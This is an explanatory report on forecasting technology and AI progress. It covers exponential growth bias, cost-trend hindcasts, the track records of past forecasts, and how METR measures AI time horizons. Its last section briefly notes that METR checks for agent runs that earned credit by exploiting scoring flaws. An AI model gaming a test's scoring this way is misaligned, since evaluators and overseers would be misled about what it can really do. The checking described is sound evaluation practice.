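Analysts can also present a growing quantity as its inverse, which falls. In Timmers and Wagenaar's *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, people made considerably smaller errors when the series fell than when it rose, and about a quarter of those who saw the falling series as numbers extrapolated it correctly. An analyst could therefore report how quickly the cost of each task is falling instead of how many tasks AI can do for a dollar.

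Practice improves predictions most when people see the right answer immediately. In one experiment that Teichman and Zamir describe, participants predicted the next value of a series 100 times, saw the correct value after each attempt and became very accurate. When they had to predict two values before seeing either, their errors were still small but about ten times larger. An official in a ministry that plans two years ahead may get feedback only a few times in a career.

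Training with less feedback has had modest results. The Economic and Social Research Institute in Dublin let people practise with a calculator that showed the cost of delaying a pension. *Underestimation of money growth and pensions* (2019) reports that practice only partly reduced people's underestimation of money growth, and mainly among those who had more education and no pension.

### Accepting the growth but not the conclusion

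Doubling times and better charts help people who cannot see where a trend leads, but some people may see it and not accept it. In *Unaware and Unaccepting* (2024), Meikle and Bonner tested both possibilities for AI in two experiments with several hundred Americans. They asked participants to imagine humans and AI decades from now. According to the University of Kansas' *People underestimate AI capabilities due to ‘exponential growth bias,’ study finds*, participants underestimated AI's capabilities because of exponential growth bias. Participants also rejected unwelcome implications of rapid progress, even when they had predicted the growth rate themselves.

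Meikle attributes the second result to motivated reasoning, the tendency to believe what one wants to be true. Most people do not want AI to become more intelligent than humans, so they conclude that it won't. Meikle expects this to happen most when the facts are ambiguous, as they are for AI several decades ahead.

The university's article contains an unintended example of the first problem. It quotes Meikle as saying that a penny doubled 64 times comes to more than 184 billion dollars, but the correct figure is about 184 quadrillion dollars, a million times as much.

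The experiments on AI are harder to interpret than those on savings or disease because nobody yet knows how capable AI will be in 20 years, so there is no correct answer to check participants' answers against. Someone who predicts a growth rate and then rejects its consequences may be avoiding an unpleasant thought, or may believe that the growth will slow or that faster computers will not bring equally large gains in intelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor accept rapid progress in capabilities but still expect slow effects, and they explain why.

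Officials can try to tell these explanations apart by asking colleagues who reject a projection which step they doubt and what evidence would change their minds. Colleagues with a reason for their doubt can usually answer, and a better chart will not persuade those without one. Officials can usefully ask the same questions of people who readily accept fast projections, since companies and investors may want AI to advance quickly.

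### Officials and experts

There is little direct evidence about the people who make policy. Teichman and Zamir note that the research they review concerns individuals, not institutions. It relies on ordinary participants, and the only exception they mention is Wagenaar and Sagaria's study, whose subjects included members of Pennsylvania's Joint Conservation Committee. The best-known evidence on officials therefore comes from this study, which Hamann criticised.

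Training reduces the bias but does not remove it. Advanced students of economics and business who had taken relevant courses still underestimated growth, though less than other students did. Experience may also help. Israelis judged the effects of inflation better than Canadians did, which may be because they had lived through very high inflation and constantly seen its results. Few officials have had similar experience with a technology that improves tenfold in a year.

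Officials who judge growth correctly may still act late if voters misjudge it. Teichman and Zamir think the bias probably contributed to slow responses to COVID-19, through officials' judgement or the public's, but they consider strong causal claims impossible. New York City had expert advice, but its mayor postponed closing schools until the city's head of disease control threatened to resign. One study they cite estimated that starting social distancing a week earlier across the United States would have prevented about half of the deaths reported by early May 2020.

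They recommend giving more weight to experts who use mathematical models. The British government had been inclined to wait, but it imposed a lockdown after researchers at Imperial College published their projections. A model that compounds growth correctly avoids the error that most participants made in these experiments. But its users still have to estimate the growth rate and how long it will last, and AI experts have also made forecasts that were too low.

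### Knowing whether growth is exponential

In the disease experiment, Schonger and Sele could mark answers as wrong because they had specified how fast cases would grow for the whole 30 days. Jones had pointed out in 1984 that no continuation of a series is correct unless the experimenter has told people what rule generates it. Policymakers never get such a rule for AI progress, so they have to work out from a few years of data whether AI is improving exponentially and whether that will continue.

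Early data rarely settle this, so Teichman and Zamir consider it overcautious to treat everything that grows quickly as a threat. They recommend close monitoring to improve predictions.

A low estimate can therefore be reasonable. Suppose a planner thinks AI's time horizon is equally likely to keep doubling every 3.6 months for two years, which would increase it a hundredfold, or to grow at that rate for one year and then stop, which would increase it tenfold. The planner might then estimate a thirtyfold increase. An experimenter who assumed that the trend would continue would count that estimate as exponential growth bias.

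The bias also affects how people judge limits. In another experiment by Wagenaar and Timmers, small squares representing duckweed spread exponentially across a pond on a screen, and participants overestimated how long the weed would take to cover it. Planners could make the same mistake about whatever eventually slows AI down. If data centres used 1% of the electricity available to them and their use doubled every year, they would need all of it in less than seven years, and half would still be unused a year before that.

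## Statistical tests of extrapolating technology trends

A few years of data rarely show whether a trend will last, so researchers have checked how often trends continued in dozens of older technologies, from transistors to beer. Their main method is hindcasting, in which they choose a past date, make a forecast from the data available by then, and compare it with what happened. Repeating this for many dates shows how large the errors of trend extrapolation usually are.

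Most of these tests concern the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit of a product, such as a transistor or a watt of solar capacity. Cost figures exist for many industries and are easy to compare, although they miss changes in quality.

### Moore's law and Wright's law

Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. In its general form, Moore's law holds that the cost of a technology falls by a constant percentage each year:

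cost in year t = C × e^(−rt)

Here C is the starting cost and r is the rate of decline. If r is 0.10, the cost falls by about 9.5% a year.

Theodore Wright proposed a different rule in 1936, after studying the cost of aeroplanes. Wright's law holds that cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production (the number of units ever made) doubles:

cost after x units = B × x^(−w)

B is a constant, and each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−w). If w is 0.32, each doubling cuts the cost by 20%.

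A government that wants a technology to become cheap can only wait if costs follow Moore's law, but if they follow Wright's law, it can bring the cost down sooner by buying more. The usual explanation for Wright's law is that manufacturers learn by making things. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, are more careful. They think production goes along with things that lower costs, such as research spending, rather than lowering costs directly.

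Past data rarely distinguish Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year, from Wright's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Suppose a product's cost falls 10% a year while its cumulative production doubles every three years. The cost then falls 27% with each doubling, and both laws fit perfectly. They give different forecasts only if production starts to grow faster or slower than before.

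### Hindcasts of 62 technologies

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six formulas, including both laws, on 62 technologies, each with 10 to 39 years of annual data. They fitted each formula to the data before a given year, forecast the cost in every later year, and repeated this for each starting year. This produced 37,745 forecast errors.

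Wright's law produced the best forecasts, but Moore's law was close behind. A typical forecast from either law was wrong by a factor of about 1.5 after ten years and nearly three after twenty. The difference between the laws was of only borderline statistical significance, and arose only because the errors from Moore's law grew slightly faster with time. Differences between technologies were about ten times as large as differences between formulas, so how erratic a technology is matters more to a planner than which law to use.

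One formula predicted a technology's cost from both time and production. It fitted past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. The extra term had let it fit chance patterns in the past data that did not recur.

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found that Wright's law was only slightly more accurate than Moore's law. When one law predicted too much progress, the other usually did too, and by a similar amount, so their agreement should give planners little reassurance.

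### Calculating the margin of error

A forecast is more useful to a planner who knows how far it is likely to miss. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived a formula for this by treating the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

log cost next year = log cost this year − r + shock

The drift, r, is the average yearly decline. The shock is a random change that persists in later years. If a shortage raises this year's cost by 15%, the forecast for every later year starts from the higher cost. A forecaster who fits a straight line to the past would instead expect the cost to return to the line.

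Call the standard deviation of the shocks K, the yearly volatility. The planner estimates r by averaging the last m yearly changes, then extrapolates t years ahead. There are two sources of error. The shocks accumulate, which contributes K²t to the variance of the forecast. The estimate of r is also slightly wrong, with a variance of K²/m, and repeating that mistake for t years contributes K²t²/m. Adding the two and taking the square root gives the typical error in log cost:

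K × √(t + t²/m)

Suppose log cost has fallen by 0.10 a year for 20 years, with a volatility of 0.15, and a planner wants to forecast the cost ten years ahead. The central forecast is e^(−1), or 37% of today's cost. The typical error is 0.15 × √(10 + 100/20), or 0.58 in log cost. One standard deviation either side of the central forecast gives a range of about 21% to 66% of today's cost, and the true cost should fall within it about two thirds of the time.

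More data would narrow this range only a little. A planner who knew the drift exactly would still face a range of 23% to 59%, because nobody can predict the shocks. With only five years of data, the range would be at least as wide as 16% to 84%. Uncertainty about the drift matters more than the shocks when planners look further ahead than their data go back, and many AI series are only a few years long.

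Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies. They made 6,391 forecasts, each from six years of data and for up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with time much as the formula predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large. The likely reason is that good and bad years tend to come in runs, so shocks cancel out less often than independent ones would. Allowing for such runs widens the ranges in the example:

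| Years ahead | Central forecast | Range from the simple formula | Range allowing for runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61% of today's cost | 42% to 88% | 37% to 99% |
| 10 | 37% | 21% to 66% | 17% to 80% |
| 20 | 14% | 5% to 35% | 4% to 49% |

The chance that the cost will be higher in ten years than it is today also rises, from about 4% to 10%.

Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improved faster were also more volatile, with volatility (K) roughly equal to 0.02 plus three quarters of the rate of improvement (r). For a technology whose log cost falls by 0.5 a year, that implies a volatility of about 0.4. With seven years of data and a three-year lead time, the central forecast would be 22% of today's cost, and the simple range about 10% to 51%. A ministry buying such a technology should expect its price to fall a lot, but would be unwise to base a fixed budget on the central forecast.

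### Solar power

Solar power is the best-known case in which simple extrapolation did better than elaborate models. Way and colleagues examined 2,905 projections, by nine teams of energy modellers, of how quickly the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections averaged 2.6% a year, and all were below 6%. The cost actually fell by 15% a year, which amounts to 80% over a decade, compared with 23% at the average projected rate.

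Such models inform climate policy around the world, although the modellers did not intend these projections as forecasts. Many of the models use Wright's law but add limits, such as a cap on how fast solar can spread or a "floor cost" below which its price can never fall. Actual costs repeatedly fell below these floors. A forecast published in 2010 that used Wright's law without such limits came far closer to solar's 2020 cost.

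Gambhir, a researcher, suggested to Quartz that experts were cautious because they risk being laughed at if they predict an 80% fall in ten years, even though solar had already had one. The review *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) describes a test of expert judgement and of models based on Moore's and Wright's laws for six energy technologies. All the methods tended to predict slower cost falls than occurred, so extrapolation, like expert judgement, can be too cautious.

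Solar costs have continued to fall since 2020. *Solar PV Installation Costs Fall 88% Since 2010* (Kizhakedath, 2026) reports International Renewable Energy Agency figures that imply an average fall of 13% a year between 2010 and 2025. If these figures are comparable with Way and colleagues', the decline slowed to about 9% a year after 2020.

Forecasts of how much solar capacity the world would install were also too low. *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes Auke Hoekstra's graph of projections by the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments. Each new projection started from the latest, higher level of annual installations and then stayed flat, so the IEA repeated something close to a no-change forecast for years while installations kept growing. Commercial analysts made similar errors. According to PV Tech, BloombergNEF predicted in 2019 that the world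 would install 124 to 157 gigawatts in 2021, and later raised that range to 160 to 209.

*Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft* (Øvrebø, 2026) reports that the IEA expects 547 GW of new solar capacity in 2026, down from 634 GW in 2025 and the first fall in more than a decade. BloombergNEF expects 556 GW, down from the 649 GW it forecast as recently as August. The main cause is a change in China's electricity market that forces solar producers to sell at much lower prices. Some large markets are also close to saturation, and operators there have to switch panels off for more hours to protect the grid. The IEA now expects 632 GW in 2030, almost the same as in 2025. The IEA's forecasts have long been too low, which is a reason to doubt that figure, but a weaker reason than it was a year ago.

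Extrapolating deployment has produced large errors in the other direction. In an appendix, Farmer and Lafond extrapolated solar's growth of 42.5% a year and projected that it would supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027, which implies about 11% in 2025. According to pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026), solar supplied just over 8% of the world's electricity that year. Electricity accounts for roughly 40% of energy use, so solar's share of all energy was about 3%. Farmer and Lafond had warned that production was more likely than cost to depart from an exponential trend, and they gave no margin of error for this forecast.

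Solar power may now provide the evidence that Nagy and colleagues lacked for telling the two laws apart. The world had about 2,400 GW of solar capacity at the end of 2025. If it added 600 GW a year, the next doubling would take four years and the one after that eight. Costs would then fall more slowly each year under Wright's law, but would keep falling at the same rate under Moore's law.

### Trends that bent

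For nuclear power, the cost trend was a better guide to future use than the deployment trend. Nuclear use grew in the 1970s about as fast as solar use has recently, and someone who extrapolated that growth in 1980 would have expected far more nuclear power than the world has today. But the cost of nuclear electricity had not been falling. It rose two- or threefold over several decades, and expert forecasts of US nuclear costs were too low by about a factor of three for much of that time.

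Aircraft speed is a clearer case of a long trend that stopped. The official speed record rose from 975 kilometres an hour in 1945 to 3,530 in 1976. If it had kept growing at the same average rate, it would now exceed 28,000, about the speed of a satellite in low orbit. Yet the 1976 record, set by an American spy plane, still stood decades later. Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, but airlines never replaced it, and today's airliners fly at about the same speed as those of the 1960s. Engineers could have built faster airliners, but fuel costs and noise made them commercially unattractive.

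Growth in the clock speed of computer processors, the number of basic steps they take each second, stopped more abruptly. Intel's fastest desktop chips went from 66 megahertz in 1993 to 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, doubling about every two years. Another 20 years at that pace would have brought them to almost 4,000 gigahertz, more than 600 times the roughly 6 gigahertz that the fastest reached in 2024. Faster chips had become too hot to cool economically. Manufacturers could still fit more transistors on a chip, and they used the extra ones to build several processors side by side. A planner who had extrapolated transistor numbers instead of clock speed would have done well.

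Even the growth in transistor numbers changed pace. *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* notes that the doubling time lengthened from one year to two, which reduces growth over a decade from about 1,000-fold to 32-fold. Trends can also accelerate. Nagy and colleagues cite evidence that information technologies have improved faster than exponentially over long periods.

### Why an S-curve looks exponential at first

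Way and colleagues note that the deployment of successful technologies tends to follow an S-curve, levelling off as the market fills. Performance can follow the same pattern as it nears a physical or economic limit. In the simplest S-curve, the logistic curve, the percentage growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling reached. At 10% of the ceiling, the rate is only a tenth lower than at the start.

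Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and initially doubles every year. If it has a ceiling of 1,000, its value after t years on a logistic curve is

1,000 / (1 + 999 × 2^(−t))

Compare this with growth that never slows:

| Year | Exponential | S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 7.9 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 |
| 7 | 128 | 114 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 |

The exponential forecast and the true curve differ by 3% after five years, too little to notice in data that vary by 15% a year, and by only about 13% after seven. By year 10 the forecast is twice the true value, and by year 15 it is 34 times too high. An institution that needs three years to prepare could therefore start while the data still looked exponential and find, by the time it finished, that growth had fallen well short of the forecast.

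The early data contain even less information about where the ceiling is. With a ceiling of 10,000 instead of 1,000, the value after five years would be 31.9 instead of 31.0, although the quantity would eventually grow ten times as large. Planners need other evidence about limits, such as how hot a chip gets or how many hours a year a grid has more solar power than it can use. Guessing a limit without such evidence is no safer than assuming there is none, as the floor costs for solar showed.

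The random-walk formula does not solve this problem, because it treats r as fixed and departures from the trend as random, whereas on an S-curve the growth rate falls steadily. Farmer and Lafond reply that their historical data include several breaks in trend, so the measured errors already reflect them. They found no significant bias in forecasts up to 11 years ahead. In longer forecasts, progress tended to be slower than predicted, as it would be if some trends were levelling off, but few series were long enough to test this.

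### Which trends get studied

The hindcasts show how well extrapolation works for technologies whose costs are known to have fallen. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no significant improvement, including nuclear power, crude oil and maize. They judged improvement on each technology's whole history, including the years their forecasts were meant to predict, which a real forecaster could not have done. This rule might have removed a product whose cost fell for ten years and then rose for ten, along with the large errors that extrapolating its cost would have produced.

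The remaining sample is also narrow. Of the 53 technologies, 39 are chemicals or metals, and much of the chemical data comes from a book published in 1972, so those series stop just before the 1973 oil crisis raised the price of the industry's main raw material. Both research teams used whatever data they could find, and there are rarely ten years of cost figures for products that failed early. Farmer and Lafond got similar results when they removed half of the technologies at random, but that check cannot show the effect of technologies missing from the original sample.

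Rapid improvement is unusual. Way and colleagues estimate that the inflation-adjusted costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly constant. Coal, oil and gas cost about what they did 140 years ago, and the cost of capturing and storing carbon dioxide has not fallen in 50 years of commercial use. Forecasting no change has worked well for these technologies, and extrapolating the trend gives nearly the same forecast because the trend is flat.

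The famous examples are also subject to selection bias. People tell the story of solar forecasts because the outcome differed so much from what experts expected. A planner who knew only that story would conclude that steep trends always continue, while one who knew only about Concorde would conclude that they stall. Planners can reduce this bias by deciding which quantity matters for a planned measure before looking at its trend, and then comparing that trend with those of all similar technologies for which data exist, including those that stalled.

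## How past forecasts of transformative technology fared

Cost trends exist only for products that people already make. To plan for things nobody has built yet, institutions have to rely on predictions, such as that cars will drive themselves by a certain date. Researchers have graded several collections of old predictions like this and found accuracy ranging from dismal to impressive. Much of the difference comes from the grading rules they used.

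### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation, published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts grade each innovation on a five-point scale. About 45% received an average grade of at least "a good prediction" that had come true.

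Forecasts of cheap worldwide communication, business use of computers and satellite broadcasts to homes got the highest grades. Forecasts of human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives got some of the lowest. About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications were right, compared with less than about half of those in other fields. Albright suggests that computing was easier to predict because in 1967 its capabilities were already rising steadily and its costs were falling steadily.

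Outside computing, people who extrapolated from past progress expected too much. Kay (1998) writes in *The future is not what it used to be* that someone who did this in 1966 for materials, transport and medicines would have expected far more than happened, and would have underestimated only electronics. Some of the inventions that did not appear, such as automated grocery stores, were feasible but unwanted.

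Kahn and Wiener were also far too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates behind their list. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) considers whether they meant that 90–95% of the innovations would arrive. Kahn and Wiener gave a separate list of 25 "less likely" innovations at even odds, "give or take a factor of five", which implies chances of about 17% to 83%. Each of the main hundred should therefore have had a better than 83% chance. A planner in 1967 could have used the list to identify possible innovations, but not to predict when they would arrive.

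Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, found that fewer than half of the American predictions from those years had come true or were coming true. Technical experts were at best slightly more accurate than other people. Predictions that things would stay the same were about as accurate as predictions of change, so assuming no change was not a safe default.

### Military technology in 2020

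In the 1990s several American authors described the equipment that armies might have by 2020. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, took 81 predictions from five such sources, including a novel by an Army intelligence officer. A panel of ten senior US Army scientists scored each prediction from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), and the average was 0.76.

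Predictions about information technology, such as sensors and cyber warfare, averaged 0.87, compared with 0.65 for predictions about physical technology, such as guns, armour and vehicles. The gap is similar to the one in Albright's results and is unlikely to be due to chance.

The grading rule helps to explain the high scores. A prediction counted as entirely true if, by 2020, any technologically developed country had a fully tested system, had one on sale or was using one experimentally. It still counted if the technology had arrived years early or no army used it widely. Kott and Perconti chose this rule because armies often wait to buy a technology until they need it, and the timing depends on politics as well as engineering.

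In *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*, Kott and Perconti (2025) told NATO that long-term forecasts can inform decisions about military research. That seems a fair use of their result, since research managers mainly need to know what is feasible. Officials who buy equipment or train people to use it also need to know when it will be ready and how many units will be in service.

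### Getting the date right

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, used a stricter rule. An event could miss its predicted date by no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and that date. For example, a technology predicted in 1990 to arrive in 2000 had to arrive between 1997 and 2003. Kott and Perconti report that 38–39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead met this rule, but only 14% of longer ones did.

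New Space Economy's *Bryce Tech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) describes research that came out of work for the US Department of Defense. The initial project checked 310 forecasts, and a 2012 extension checked 1,055. Forecasts based on numerical trends did better than those based on opinion. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods were best at predicting when.

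*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) applied the 30% rule to 435 forecasts made at least ten years ahead. They came from 16 documents and covered population, the economy and other subjects as well as technology. About 35% passed. Forecasts more than 20 years ahead did as well as those ten years ahead, possibly because the rule allows a three-year error in a ten-year forecast but a nine-year error in a thirty-year one.

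Quantitative trend analysis had a 48% success rate and expert opinion 16%, but subject matter could explain much of this gap. Nearly all the expert forecasts came from one 1964 study by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. The quantitative forecasts came from three documents with very different success rates: 68% for a NASA report on space, 43% for a United Nations report on population and 20% for one on agriculture.

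Mullins also concludes that every method beat random guessing, but the figures do not support this. The estimated success rate for a random guess was 21%, while expert forecasts scored 17% after extreme cases were removed. Mullins tested for methods that were clearly worse than guessing, found none, and treated that as evidence that every method was better.

Some forecasts in the same data were right about what would happen but wrong about when. Of the 423 forecasts in the main analysis, 236 (56%) had come true at some point, but only 152 (36%) had done so near the predicted date. Mullins found that, among events that had occurred, forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late. If someone predicted a technology for 2000 and it still did not exist in 2018, the forecast was left out of this comparison because it had no date error to include in the average.

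The studies therefore measured different things:

| Study | Predictions | What counted as correct | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations for 2000 | Judges agreed on average that it had arrived | 45% correct |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies for 2020 | A working system existed somewhere by 2020 | Average score of 0.76 |
| Fye and colleagues | Technology forecasts more than ten years ahead | The event came close to the predicted date | 14% correct |
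| Mullins | 435 forecasts on several subjects, ten or more years ahead | The event came close to the predicted date | 35% correct |

### Why few old forecasts can be graded

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, examined how far to trust forecasts of ten years or more but could learn little from the historical record. Many forecasts are too vague to judge. One from 1964 predicted "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988 without saying how accurate they had to be. Another predicted "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, which might or might not include a computer good only at chess.

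Even a precise forecast can be right under one grading rule and wrong under another. A 1972 forecast put the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air at 380 parts per million by 2000. The actual figure was about 370 that year and reached 380 around 2005. The forecast would be wrong under a strict reading but right under the 30% rule, with three years to spare.

Even when forecasts can be graded clearly, the scores are hard to interpret. Forecasters rarely stated probabilities, so a 50% success rate could reflect good judgement or severe overconfidence. Someone who predicts only obvious things will score well, and studies seldom compare forecasts with a simple alternative, such as assuming that the previous trend continues. Fye and colleagues and Mullins compared forecasts with random guesses, but Muehlhauser does not find those comparisons convincing. Many forecasters also had little reason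 to be careful, because nobody planned to check their work.

Grading also misses the technologies that nobody predicted. Kott and Perconti did not try to count these, although they consider failing to foresee a technology as serious as predicting one that never comes. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* describes forecasts as generally too optimistic, but cites computers and mobile phones as technologies whose success surprised even some of their developers.

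### The dispute over futurists

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, has argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century for humanity. Sceptics replied that people have always been bad at predicting the distant future. To test this, Karnofsky had the consultancy Arb Research grade predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, who were famous for their science fiction rather than the accuracy of their predictions. Arb searched about a third of their non-fiction and marked each prediction correct, incorrect or ambiguous.

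Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, reports that among predictions looking at least 30 years ahead, excluding ambiguous cases, Asimov was right 44% of the time, Clarke 47% and Heinlein 32%. If the ambiguous cases count as misses, the scores fall to 35%, 40% and 28%. Most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb usually assigned them the average time span of the same author's dated predictions. Of the predictions that were clearly right or wrong, only 18 were difficult, definitely dated and about technology, and 11 of those were correct.

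The results also depend on the graders' judgement. Leech, who worked on the project for Arb, often smirked at a claim before realising that it had come true under a different name. Clarke forecast in 1964 that satellites would let people contact friends anywhere on Earth without knowing where those friends were. The forecast impressed Karnofsky, who disagreed when Arb lowered its difficulty rating.

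The programmer Dan Luu reached a much harsher verdict in 2022. He started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found that all of them had poor records. Patrick Dixon was right 10% of the time, Ray Kurzweil 7% and Michio Kaku 3%, while several others were too vague to score. Kurzweil had claimed 86%, and Luu arrived at 7% by checking the list of predictions that one article cited to support that claim.

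Karnofsky cites two assessments of predictions that Kurzweil made in 1999. The predictions for 2009 were true or partly true about as often as they were false. For 2019, false predictions outnumbered true ones by almost three to one. *Assessing Kurzweil* nevertheless calls him "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment", because even 30% accuracy would be much better than chance for predictions with many possible outcomes.

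The verdicts differ partly because the graders studied different people and gave different amounts of credit. *Dan Luu on Futurist Predictions*, a reply to Luu, makes a similar point about how differently people evaluate track records. The graders also asked different questions. Karnofsky asked whether thoughtful people can make surprising predictions that have a reasonable chance of being right, and deliberately ignored how confident they were. Luu asked which ways of predicting deserve trust. A success rate of 40% may justify a cheap precaution but is a poor basis for a budget that depends on one prediction.

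Luu's criticism of Kurzweil's method is more useful to planners than the 7% figure. Luu argues that Kurzweil assumed almost everything improves exponentially and chose figures to fit. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within a decade the annual rise would exceed a year. The actual annual increase was about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and the long-run curve was roughly straight or flattening. He also expected computer performance to grow ever faster, although chip engineers already knew that smaller transistors would soon stop bringing the usual gains in speed.

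The more accurate predictors in Luu's comparison knew their subjects in depth and learned from their mistakes. But Luu picked them from memory, knowing they had done well, so they are weaker evidence for what works than the futurists are for what fails.

### Nuclear power, self-driving cars and early AI

In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". The measurements of the time supported this view. Nearly all the particles that experimenters fired at atoms missed, and the process used far more energy than it released. Nobody had yet observed a self-sustaining reaction. Chemists in Berlin split uranium in 1938, and a team in Chicago ran the first reactor in 1942.

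Twelve years later, Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, predicted electricity "too cheap to meter", which many people took as a promise about nuclear power. No American company had yet run a commercial nuclear plant, so there were no operating costs to extrapolate from. The later optimists were right that nuclear power was possible, which Rutherford had denied, but they underestimated its cost, and that cost limited how widely countries used it.

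In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to experience self-driving cars within five years. In 2019 Elon Musk expected a million Tesla robotaxis on the road the following year. Companies testing in California had to report publicly how often a human took over. In Google's cars this happened about once every 1,200 miles in 2015 and once every 5,000 in 2016. Progress was rapid, but American drivers typically cover hundreds of thousands of miles between police-reported crashes. Takeovers are not crashes, so the comparison is rough, but it gave reason to doubt that the cars were nearly ready to drive everywhere without help.

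Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a fully driverless service to the public in part of Phoenix in 2020, three years after Brin's date. By 2026 it was providing hundreds of thousands of paid rides a week in several American cities, while Americans made billions of car trips a week. *Global Trends 2030*, a US intelligence report, forecast that people would be enjoying self-driving cars by 2030, according to the Washington Times (2012). Some people already are, so whether the forecast succeeds depends on how many people it was meant to cover.

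In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person could. Programs of the time could prove theorems in logic and play a respectable game of draughts, but nobody had measured how those abilities related to the full range of human work. In 1985 machines could do only a small part of that work. Simon's forecast failed even though it was about computing, the field with the best forecasting record. This suggests that a field's record is little reason to trust a prediction with no measured trend behind it.

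Simon's error was common. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. More than a third put its arrival 15 to 25 years away. Experts' dates looked much like those of non-experts and those in predictions that had already failed. A forecast that human-level AI was 20 years away was therefore weak evidence of when it would arrive, although forecasters since 2016 have had better measurements.

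### Whether, when and how widely

People who grade past forecasts have mostly checked whether a technology arrived, and sometimes when. They have looked far less at how many people used it, although that may be what a hospital regulator or an employment ministry most needs to know. One exception is TechCast, a forecasting project that predicts when 30% of potential users in industrialised countries will have adopted a technology. Kott and Perconti report that its ten-year forecasts were off by an average of three years in one direction and one in the other. TechCast's figures apparently rest on experts' opinions of whether adoption had reached 30%, so they are weaker evidence than sales or usage data would be.

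Wise found that predictions of a technology's effects were significantly less accurate than predictions of the technology itself. Kokotajlo's 2021 essay on AI was also less accurate about the effects of AI than about the technology.

New Space Economy recommends separate forecasts for technical feasibility, demonstration, deployment, adoption and economic effect, with signs to look for along the way. A health ministry could estimate the chances that an AI system will match radiologists in a trial by 2028, that hospitals will be able to buy it by 2029 and that a tenth of them will use it by 2031. It could then leave the forecasts unedited and grade them every year, as the roboticist Rodney Brooks began doing with his dated predictions from 2018 in *Predictions Scorecard* (Brooks, 2019). If the system goes on sale on time but few hospitals buy it, the ministry can postpone hiring inspectors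 while it continues to draft the rules.

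## What measured AI trends show, and how far they can be extended

When Herbert Simon predicted in 1965 that machines would soon do any work a person could, there was no measured trend to check the prediction against. Planners now have several such trends, the best known being the growth of AI's time horizon on software tasks. To extend that trend safely, they need to know how METR measures the time horizon, because some weaknesses in the measurement affect only the trend's level, while others affect its slope. The slope may also be changing, since AI companies now use their AI systems to build the next ones.

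### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. METR hires skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on self-contained tasks such as writing a function or training a classifier. It defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, which one very slow person skews less than an ordinary average. AI agents then attempt each task six times, and software scores the results. METR's staff also look for runs in which the AI earned credit by exploiting a flaw in the scoring.

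METR then fits a curve for each AI model:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the chance that the model succeeds at a task that takes a person t minutes, so the left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of success. α reflects how capable the model is, and β reflects how quickly those odds fall as tasks get longer. The left-hand side is zero when p is 50%, so the time horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes.

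Suppose a model has even odds on a two-hour task, and its odds halve each time the task doubles in length. Its chance of success is then 80% on a 30-minute task, 33% on a four-hour task and 20% on an eight-hour task. Its 50% time horizon is two hours and its 80% time horizon is 30 minutes. The curve has only two constants, so results at one task length affect the estimates at others. In a note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) acknowledged that better results on very hard tasks can even lower a model's 80% time horizon. Planners who care about reliability should therefore treat the 80% figures with extra caution.

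METR plots each leading model's time horizon against its release date on a logarithmic chart, where the slope of the line gives the doubling time. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR estimates the time horizons without using release dates, so the method does not build exponential growth into the result.

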